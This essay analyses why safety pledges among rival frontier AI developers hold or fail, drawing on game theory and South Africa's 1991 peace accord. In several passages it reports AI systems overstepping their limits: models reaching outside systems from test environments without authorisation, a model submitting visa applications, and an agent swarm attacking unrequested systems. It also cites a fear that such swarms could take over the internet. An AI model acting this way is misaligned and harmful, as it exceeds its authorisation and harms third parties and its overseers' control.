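# Negotiated codes of conduct among rivals and what they teach about safety commitments by frontier AI developers

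## Why rivals' promises fail and what can make them hold

A code of conduct is a written set of rules that competitors agree to follow, whether or not it is legally enforceable. Political parties have signed such codes before elections, governments and armed groups after ceasefires, and companies after accidents that discredited a whole industry. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, sign them too. A recent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which President Trump called "morally binding", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). For all these codes, the questions are what makes rivals keep their word when they distrust one another and each could gain by cheating, who decides whether one of them has broken it, and what happens if one has.

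Rivals who sign codes of conduct for an election are in much the same position as companies that sign them while racing to build AI. A party that buys votes, a militia that hides its rifles and a company that skips a safety test all gain an edge over rivals who behave. Each knows that the others are tempted too, and would still rather see everyone hold back than see everyone cheat. Often no court will step in, because the state is weak, is itself one of the rivals, or prefers to leave the matter to the signatories. Many AI researchers describe their own industry this way. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to slow AI development, on the ground that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single company from slowing alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety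 slowdown*. The comparison is weakest on whether the contest repeats. Parties meet again at the next election and clothing brands place new orders every season, but an AI developer may believe that one lead will settle the contest for good.

### The commitment problem

The commitment problem is the difficulty of trusting a promise that its maker will later gain by breaking. The economist Thomas Schelling gave an early account of it in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), starting from the legal "right" of corporations to be sued. Nobody wants a lawsuit, but a company that nobody could sue would find no lenders, since nothing would stop it from keeping the money. The threat of a lawsuit makes its promise to repay believable. A credible commitment is a promise that others can believe because breaking it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it.

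Such commitments can be hard to find even when both sides want one. Schelling's example is a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go but fears that the prisoner will talk. Both may search for a way to guarantee the prisoner's silence. One way is for the prisoner to commit some act in front of the kidnapper that the kidnapper could use to blackmail him.

Promises can hold when the parties will deal with each other again, because losing later agreements would outweigh the gain from cheating once. Schelling added that the parties can create repeated dealings by dividing one bargain into pieces. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross provided the other does, whoever gives first risks being the only one to give. If they alternate small gifts, neither ever risks more than one small gift.

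This remedy stops working in civil wars. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter 1997) starts from the fact that 55 per cent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended through negotiation, against 20 per cent of civil wars. Two states that make peace keep their armies behind their own borders, so a state whose enemy cheats is roughly where it was before. The sides in a civil war must disarm to form one country, which takes away their only means of punishing a breach. Even if they disarm gradually, one side eventually reaches a point where it can no longer defend itself, and its enemy need only wait for it. Because both sides can see that point coming, they may fight on after settling every issue between them.

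Walter's answer was for an outside power to guarantee the terms. In the 41 civil wars she studied, all six settlements with a guarantor held, while 33 of the 35 wars without one ended in victory for one side. That contrast overstates the guarantors' effect, since the sides never negotiated in 24 of the 35. Among the 17 wars with formal talks, all six with a guarantor ended in a settlement, compared with two of the eleven without one. The gap is still wide, but the numbers are small, and outside powers may have preferred wars whose fighters were ready to stop. Later statistical studies of peace agreements face the same doubt. The two wars settled without a guarantor, in Colombia and Yemen, fit the theory because neither side in either war had a standing army of its own to disband.

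A guarantor's promise can also be empty, so Walter required that the outside power have its own interest in the outcome, enough force to punish either side, and some visible sign of resolve, such as troops already in place. She also noticed that weak guarantees were enough where the treaty itself divided power in detail, as in Sudan in 1972, while strong ones accompanied treaties that left the division vague.

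### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists reduce the problem to a two-player game called the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies promise each other to test a product fully before selling it. The table gives each company's profit in one round of business, with the first company's profit listed first.

| | Second company keeps the promise | Second company cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **First company keeps the promise** | 2, 2 | −5, 6 |
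| **First company cheats** | 6, −5 | 0, 0 |

A company earns more by cheating whatever its rival does. It earns 6 instead of 2 if the rival is honest, and 0 instead of −5 if the rival cheats. So both cheat and earn nothing, though each would have earned 2 if both had been honest. Schelling used the same game to show why people need promises. He pointed out that if the players move in turn, one enforceable promise is enough, because the player who is free to cheat can go first. If they move at the same time, both must make enforceable promises. Companies that develop products in secret are in effect moving at the same time.

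### A small model of a promise that holds

Rivals rarely meet only once, and repetition changes the sum. Suppose the two companies play the game round after round and cooperate until one of them catches the other cheating, after which cooperation ends for good. Four quantities decide whether honesty pays:

- *g* is what a company gains in the round when it cheats. In the table it is 6 − 2 = 4.
- *q* is the probability that a given act of cheating comes to light.
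- *L* is what the cheat loses in every later round once cooperation has ended. Here it is 2 − 0 = 2.
- *d* is the worth of a future round relative to the present one. If *d* is 0.9, a profit of 1 in the next round counts as 0.9 today, and in the round after that as 0.81.

The later losses add up to *d* × *L* / (1 − *d*) in today's terms, and the cheat suffers them with probability *q*. Keeping the promise therefore pays if

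*d* × *q* × *L* ≥ (1 − *d*) × *g*.

A company gains no more by cheating repeatedly than by cheating once, because if it escapes detection it faces the same choice again at the same odds. Economists use this kind of calculation to study cartels. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) applies it to two sellers who keep a price high by agreement. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) proved a condition for such arrangements and had the proof checked by computer.

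With *g* = 4, *L* = 2 and *d* = 0.9, the future losses are worth 18, so a detection chance of only 4/18, or about 22 per cent, is enough to deter cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models two countries that agree to restrain their AI development, gives a similar threshold of about 32 per cent in its worked example. But this kind of deterrence works only on a rival that calculates the payoffs correctly. At the 32 per cent threshold, a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68 per cent of the time, which is too often if a single success could be disastrous.

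If *d* falls to 0.6, the future losses shrink to 3, less than the 4 that cheating brings, so even certain detection would not deter it. With these payoffs, no amount of monitoring is enough once *d* is below two-thirds. The value of *d* reflects both patience and the odds that the dealings will continue, so it is too low if each round has more than one chance in three of being the last. An AI company that expects the next generation of models to decide the race has little future business with its rivals to lose. Higher stakes also make cheating harder to deter. At *d* = 0.9, if cheating brings 10 instead of 4, the chance of detection must rise to 56 per cent, and if cheating brings more than 18, nothing the two companies do to each other will be enough.

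An outside penalty can fill the gap. Suppose that a court or regulator also makes a detected cheat pay a fine *F* in the next round. The condition becomes

*d* × *q* × (*L* / (1 − *d*) + *F*) ≥ *g*.

With *d* = 0.6 and a 50% chance of detection, the fine must be about 8.3, roughly twice what the cheater gained. A backstop is an authority, usually the state, that can step in when the signatories fail to police themselves, and it serves as Walter's guarantor.

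### Monitoring, adjudication and sanction

Any code needs a monitor to find out what the signatories are doing and an adjudicator to decide whether a given act broke the code. Someone must also impose a sanction on a signatory in breach, such as ending cooperation or levying a fine.

The probability *q* depends on both the monitor and the adjudicator. If the monitor finds half of all breaches and the adjudicator upholds half of the complaints, *q* is 25 per cent and the promise in the first example just holds. If the monitor finds only 40 per cent of breaches, *q* drops to 20 per cent and the promise fails.

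*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models how record-keeping, judging and punishment can work together without state enforcement. In the model, inspired by the medieval fairs of Champagne, traders who never meet twice can consult a private judge. Before a deal, a trader pays the judge to learn whether the other has any unpaid judgments. Afterward, a cheated trader can pay to bring a complaint, and the judge may award damages. The loser can refuse to pay, but the refusal goes on record and no informed trader will deal honestly with him again. Surveying the historical research, Ogilvie and Carus (2014) found that economic history does not support the belief that such private judges substituted for public authorities, so the model is better evidence about incentives than about how medieval trade was enforced.

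Its main lesson is that damages must be large enough to deter cheating and to make a complaint worth the victim's trouble, but no larger than the value of staying in the agreement, or the offender will leave instead of paying. In the example above, a company with *d* = 0.9 would pay up to 18 to keep cooperation going, so the rivals could fine each other without outside help. With *d* = 0.6 it would pay at most 3, so a fine of 8.3 would need an authority that can collect from a company that would rather leave.

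The judge in this model also has to judge accurately. Outsiders cannot easily tell a real breach from a rival's opportunistic accusation, and rivals have reasons to make such accusations because a finding of breach damages a competitor and justifies retaliation. Retaliation is itself profitable in a prisoner's dilemma, as Milgrom and his colleagues noted, so a company that wants to cheat can accuse its rival first and call its own cheating punishment.

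A small extension of the inequality shows how much wrongful findings cost. Suppose that in any round an honest signatory has a probability *e* of being found guilty. Honesty now pays only if

*d* × (*q* − *e*) × *L* ≥ (1 − *d* + *d* × *e*) × *g*.

Wrongful findings weaken the incentive to comply because they narrow the difference between how honest and dishonest members are treated, and shorten the time in which honest members benefit from the code. In the first example, an error rate of 5 per cent raises the necessary detection chance from 22 to 37 per cent, and a rate of 10 per cent raises it to 52 per cent. If the error rate is above roughly 26 per cent, no detection rate is high enough. A code with vigilant monitors and a careless adjudicator can therefore do worse than one with lax monitors and a careful adjudicator.

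One response is to punish only on accumulated evidence. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies players who see each other's actions but cannot be sure from any single action that the other has deviated. The players run a statistical test on the record and retaliate only when it signals a breach. The paper shows that sufficiently patient players can then cooperate. A stricter test is less likely to punish a player who has kept the agreement, but it takes longer to detect one who has broken it.

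### Where the model is too simple

The model has two players, but most codes have more. Dasdan, drawing on Schelling's later work, described how the temptation to cheat grows with the size of the group when the gain from cheating is fixed and each participant bears only a small share of the harm. It becomes easier for a signatory to free ride, enjoying the reputation a code brings without following it. Ending cooperation also becomes a poor punishment, because it harms honest participants along with the cheat.

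The payoffs are also fixed and known to both sides. In a technology race neither is true, and the shared danger may grow. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two profit-seeking AI firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities outrun safety, both firms face a rising risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the strategies they focus on. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can hold back without government intervention. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and restraint are stable, and a code might do most good there by giving each firm grounds to expect restraint from the other. Greater patience also favours restraint in their model, consistent with the role of *d* above.

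Finally, the model assumes that a breach is recognisable once someone looks. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a longer delay lets a cheat build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Some promises are also too loose for anyone to check. Schelling's example was a country that agrees to stimulate its exports "as much as possible". He advised writing the bargain around something visible, even if it is not quite what the parties care about. For example, a buyer of votes who cannot see into the polling booth pays if his candidate wins, and an employer treats a set loss of stock as evidence of theft. A promise to develop AI responsibly is loose in the same way as the promise about exports. A promise to give outside testers thirty days with each new model before its release may capture less of what matters,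 but a monitor can check it and an adjudicator can rule on it.

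## What frontier AI developers have promised one another

Frontier developers have been signing safety pledges since July 2023. The early pledges were as loose as Schelling's export promise, and outsiders who tried to count how many companies had kept them first had to decide what counted as keeping them. The pledges of late 2026 are firmer, and some include dates. Still, no agreement among the companies gives anyone the authority to rule that one of them has broken a pledge, and that authority exists only where governments have passed laws.

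### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to let testers attack their models before release, to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report publicly what their models could do.

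The White House appointed no one to monitor the commitments, so academics later assessed how well companies had kept them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent and Apple lowest with 13. The average for the security of model weights was only 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

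A low score is weak evidence of a broken promise, because only one of the eight commitments required the companies to publish anything. A company may guard its model weights well without disclosing how. The scores also cannot show whether the pledges changed anyone's behaviour, since the companies might have done the same things without them. For the first seven signatories, the commitments also covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company could argue that they did not apply to a model that only matched its rivals'.

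Companies made more exact promises in the next round, at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework that set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explained what the company would do if a model reached them. Each also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not bring the risk back below a threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such promises "if-then commitments". *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) records that the frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

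By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework. The eight that had not included all three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Not every published framework included the hardest promise. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the twelve documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set conditions for halting the release of a model and eight set conditions for halting its development. Only six of the twenty signatories had included both, as they had promised in Seoul: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42.

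The frameworks vary widely in quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8, with a median of 18. Those criteria are harsh for a young industry, and a fairer benchmark may be 54 per cent, the score a company would get by copying the best practices already in use among its peers. The paper also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" when describing drastic steps like a pause, and did not make clear who would have the final say.

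### The White House Accord

President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI). The signatories included the chief executives Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Elon Musk signed for xAI and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for OpenAI, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Later lists name Musk's company as SpaceX, which bought xAI in 2026. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord, nor did any Chinese developer.

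The terms fill about one page. Each company promises to set up what the signatories call four layers of controls and audits, whose wording appears in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026):

1. **Controls on the models.** The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It watches for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and makes sure that its models do not break into computer systems.
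2. **An internal team.** Staff check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problem they reveal.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from everyone above and ensure that the company acts on them.

The clause about breaking into computer systems came after Anthropic reported four occasions on which its Claude models reached outside systems from test environments without authorisation, and after Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents.

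Listed companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal auditors, an outside firm and an audit committee of the board. Unlike financial auditors, AI auditors don't yet have common standards to follow or regulators to answer to, although the signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety.

The arrangement is weakest as a means of reassuring rivals. Each company chooses its own auditor, which reports to that company's own board, and none of the four layers provides for sharing the findings with the other five signatories or the public. An auditor may therefore make a company more likely to catch its own mistakes without informing its rivals, whereas cheating in the model above is deterred by *q*, the chance that someone able to respond finds out. The accord also reads as six parallel promises rather than a bargain. The signatories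 declared, "Every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and no company's duties depend on whether the others perform theirs.

No one has the job of deciding whether a company has broken the accord, and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", whereas David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the matter as settled, according to Basu.

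The nearest thing to a monitor is a government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, is one of his three deputies. It took up its first case within days, after a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force told AI companies to report and immediately correct any rogue behaviour by their products. Its leaders added that late notification or a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated".

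It is not clear what the task force could do to a company that ignored this. Members discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting, on 15 October, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. They did adopt a charter that gives the task force 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord, and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system through which companies give the government early warning of hacks and other failures. Members also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers that will cover "model control and accountability", as Gold wrote in *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). Ferguson's agency can already sue companies that deceive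 the public and has done so over broken privacy policies, but suing over a broken safety pledge would be a new use of that power.

At a meeting on 3 December, the task force and the six companies set deadlines for the accord. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor as saying that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement".

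Outsiders can now check the commitment in a limited way. On 1 January anyone can ask the six companies who their auditors are, and a company without an answer will have missed its own deadline. This check does not cover the quality of the audits. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, as Stan pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026), and a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a narrow review. The companies also have not defined the "critical areas" their controls are meant to cover, and they face no penalty for being late, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

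Faisal also reported that the task force will now deal with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, instead of one by one. Wang and colleagues listed the forum's 2025 members as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Unless the forum has since admitted Nvidia and Musk's company, two of the six signatories will be dealing with the government through a body they do not belong to.

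### The Paris Call

Six weeks after the White House ceremony, French President Emmanuel Macron convened about fifty leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, which governments and companies both signed. Published lists of the signatories differ. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, the tenth being Sakana AI.

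On either list, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the accord and the Paris Call. Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company did not sign the Call. Nor did the American and Chinese governments, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. A safety promise that covers only two of the leading American developers does little to ease their fear of being overtaken by the others.

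The developers' duties vary in strength. They "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build in a way to shut down any model within their control, including during training and internal use. The shutdown promise is the most concrete in the document, and the accord has no equivalent. Developers will also support testing by independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing arrangements, so a company that already restricts outside testers could keep doing so. They only "acknowledge" the danger that users will remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

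The Call commits signatories to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation by third parties. The strength of this promise therefore depends on the authorities in a signatory's home country. A French company must follow the European Union's AI law with or without the Call, while the United States has no federal regulator of frontier models to set standards for an American company.

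Signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format in a shared public repository. If they follow through, rivals and researchers could compare companies directly, which the accord does not make possible. They agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" in sharing news of serious incidents. The text has no deadlines. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call was too weak, and Stanciuc noted that it set no shared limits on risk.

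### Plans for a common monitor

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning their own body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which could provide some of the missing mechanisms. They have modelled it on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The news site The Information revealed the plan on 24 September, five days before the White House ceremony, and Stan summarised it in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

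The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Certification would meet one of the main objections to the accord, because a company could no longer pass off a friendly consultant as an independent auditor. The authority's powers over a member that failed its tests remain undecided. The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order to create one failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, so they are designing the authority without government backing.

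Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a broader plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that AI developers must slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and in a recent incident a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

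- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives a team of outside experts continuing, employee-like access. The evaluators verify that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of competition law.
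- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for other developers, and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. But a bank cannot send its supervisors away, whereas Anthropic could presumably ask its evaluators to leave, so his version depends much more on the company's goodwill. Still, an embedded evaluator is much more likely than an annual auditor to catch a breach, particularly one during training, before other outsiders have seen the model.

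In November, Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the evaluators had begun work, and he outlined a law that would make such access compulsory. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic would hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research into greater capabilities. Smaller-scale research would continue.

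Six weeks is a short delay compared with the six to twelve months in which Amodei feared that a swarm could become so dangerous. The delay is more valuable as a signal, since a company that did not care about safety would have less reason to accept it. Amodei hopes that rivals will copy such steps because they compete for the same staff. He asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says that those companies then become much more interested in it. Losing recruits would be a real penalty for companies that lag behind, but the only evidence for this effect so far is his own account, and it would work best on practices that are easy to copy.

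### Where the law already binds

Four laws now apply to frontier developers, who cannot withdraw from them as they can from a pact. The broadest is the European Union's AI Act, whose duties for makers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. A company can show that it meets these duties by signing the code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories to the code's safety chapter must write a safety framework and submit it to the Commission's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

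Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk and, as a last resort, restrict a model or remove it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in revenue could be fined €600 million. A single public body can therefore monitor companies, judge whether they have complied and impose a sanction large enough to matter, subject to review by the courts. However, the Act governs models placed on the European market and may not cover one that a developer uses only in its own laboratories in California.

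California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does cover internal use. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The statute therefore makes a company's voluntary promises in its framework legally enforceable. It also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since vague promises are harder to violate. Stelling and colleagues noted that it remained legally unclear what would count as a violation.

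The penalty is also small. If a company has a 50% chance of getting caught, a $1 million fine by itself deters only breaches worth less than $500,000 to it. OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in September 2026, according to press reports that Basu cited.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to the trade publication The Paypers (*New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). From then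 on, a signatory that hired an auditor under the White House Accord and quietly let the contract lapse would be answerable under Illinois law.

### Accusations without a judge

Two disputes show what happens when someone accuses a developer of breaking a pledge that is not legally binding. In late March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without its usual safety test report. Critics pointed to the 2023 commitment to report publicly on new models and to the transparency Google had promised in Seoul. Tulsee Doshi, who led product development for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that Google regarded the release as "experimental" and would publish the documentation later. A short model card (a summary of a model's abilities and test results) appeared in mid-April, and critics found it thin.

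In August 2025, as *TIME* reported, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

The Seoul commitments did not specify whether a model that paying customers can use counts as released if its maker calls it experimental, or how soon after release a report must appear. There was no adjudicator to settle these questions, and the British and South Korean governments, which hosted the summit, had not given themselves the power to do so. The parliamentarians could embarrass Google but could not require it to explain itself further, and Google had no way to clear its name if it was right.

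The other dispute is about the central promise of the Seoul commitments. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade the leading developers. In the 2026 edition, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had once promised to stop development if a model came close to certain danger levels, but had since weakened or dropped that promise. They called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. All four are among the six companies whose frameworks had contained both halves of the promise to halt. If the reviewers are right, at most two of the twenty Seoul signatories, Microsoft and G42, still fully stand by both halves.

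The institute has long pressed for drastic action on AI risk, and several of its seven reviewers share its fears, so the companies could fairly object to being judged by them. But Stelling and colleagues, working separately with a different method, had already found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. They added that outsiders could not easily tell a retreat from a sensible update, because companies did not publish a log of changes and the reasons for them.

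People can disagree about whether weakening a pledge amounts to breaking it. All twelve frameworks that METR compared allowed for revision, so a company could rewrite its framework without violating it. Doing so might still violate the Seoul commitment, which had no clause allowing a signatory to relax its promise when a rival pulled ahead. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the company's own change by pointing to competition, telling *TIME* in February 2026 that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

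Kaplan's defence follows the logic of the prisoner's dilemma, and it may have been correct. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which lets each relax its safeguards when it believes others have relaxed theirs. Such retaliation can sustain an agreement if the parties can see who defected first. But each Seoul signatory decides for itself whether a rival has defected, and no one can correct it if it is mistaken.

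## South Africa: from a peace accord to an election code enforced in court

When British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, no forum existed to settle the dispute. South Africa's political parties also lacked one in 1991, when their supporters were killing one another. In the National Peace Accord that September, they agreed to a code of conduct and to private arbitration of disputes under it, but gave the arbitrators no power to punish. Parliament later wrote a similar code into electoral law, and a court can now fine a party that breaks it, take away some of its votes or cancel its registration.

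### How enemies came to sign

The white-minority government of President F. W. de Klerk had legalised the African National Congress (ANC), Nelson Mandela's liberation movement, in February 1990. Talks on a new constitution were expected, but ANC supporters were fighting supporters of the Inkatha Freedom Party, a mainly Zulu party led by Mangosuthu Buthelezi. Nearly 700 people died in August 1990 alone, according to Olukotun's *The spirit of the National Peace Accord*. The ANC accused the government of secretly funding Inkatha, and the accusation was largely true.

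Everyone who offered to host peace talks looked partisan to at least one of the parties. Inkatha rejected the South African Council of Churches, which it saw as an ally of the ANC. The ANC rejected a summit called by De Klerk, which it saw as propaganda from a government that shared the blame for the violence. Church leaders and business executives then worked together and agreed with the parties to treat De Klerk's summit, in May 1991, as one step in a longer process that the government would not run. A committee of 13 people from the churches and business took over the process.

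Chris Spies, who later organised one of the regional peace committees, described the drafting in the journal Accord's *Owning the process* (2002). The committee kept party leaders out of the drafting, fearing that they would get stuck in fixed positions. Junior delegates did the work in five groups, each with three people each from the government, the ANC and Inkatha, and one each from the churches and business.

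The leaders signed the accord on 14 September 1991. Spies counted 27 political, trade union and government signatories, while the Peace Agreements Database's *National Peace Accord* gives the number as more than forty organisations. The far right stayed away. Two black nationalist groups, the Pan-Africanist Congress and the Azanian People's Organisation, supported the aims but refused to sit in any body that included the government. The three main antagonists all signed, but the accord did not bind the groups most hostile to a compromise.

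The code's first test came within hours. *Peacemaking and Peacebuilding in South Africa* (Carmichael, 2022) recounts that about four thousand Inkatha supporters had gathered outside the hall, many with spears and clubs. The police offered to store the weapons in an armoured vehicle, but nobody accepted. Mandela denounced the crowd from the podium. Buthelezi, who had just signed a ban on weapons at political gatherings, did not apologise and accused Mandela of breaking the code by calling him a "surrogate" of the government.

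### What the parties and the police promised

The party code in the *National Peace Accord* is about two pages long. Signatories promised not to kill, threaten or intimidate anyone over politics, not to break up rivals' meetings or destroy their posters, and not to use language likely to incite violence. They also ruled out "any wilfully false allegation" at political meetings. Parties had to tell the authorities the date, place and route of each rally, exchange the names and telephone numbers of local leaders, and help the police catch offenders, including their own members. Elsewhere in the accord, they agreed not to form private armies.

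The police had a longer and more exact list of duties. Officers had to use minimum force and treat all parties alike, which an outsider would find hard to judge in any single case. But they also had to wear visible identification and number their vehicles, which anyone in the street could check. Schelling recommended visible proxies of this kind. In each region, a lawyer chosen from the legal profession's nominees supervised the investigation of complaints against officers. The government promised not to run covert operations for or against any party.

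### Who watched and who judged

The National Peace Committee, with about 60 members drawn from the signatories and the original organisers, oversaw the accord. John Hall, a business leader, and Stanley Mogoba, a bishop, co-chaired it. A small National Peace Secretariat under a lawyer, Antonie Gildenhuys, set up eleven regional committees, in which parties sat with churches, unions, employers, the police and the army. Below them were about 260 local committees. By 1993 this structure cost more than $12 million a year, most of it from the national budget.

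A complaint that a party had broken the code went through these steps:

1. The parties tried to settle the matter themselves, preferably where it had happened.
2. If they failed, the National Peace Committee or one of its sub-committees took it up. The committee decided by consensus.
3. If the committee could not agree, a legally trained arbitrator heard the case in private. The parties chose the arbitrator together. If they could not, the committee had 21 days to do so, and after that its chair made the choice.
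4. An arbitrator who found a breach ordered the party either to distance itself publicly from what had happened or to take steps to prevent a repeat, and set a deadline.
5. After the deadline the arbitrator held a second hearing to check whether the party had obeyed, and reported to the committee.

The third step was well designed. An accused party could block consensus in the committee but not the appointment of an arbitrator, because the final decision belonged to a chair who represented none of the signatories. The second hearing was also a good idea, since it made the arbitrator return to the case after press coverage had decreased.

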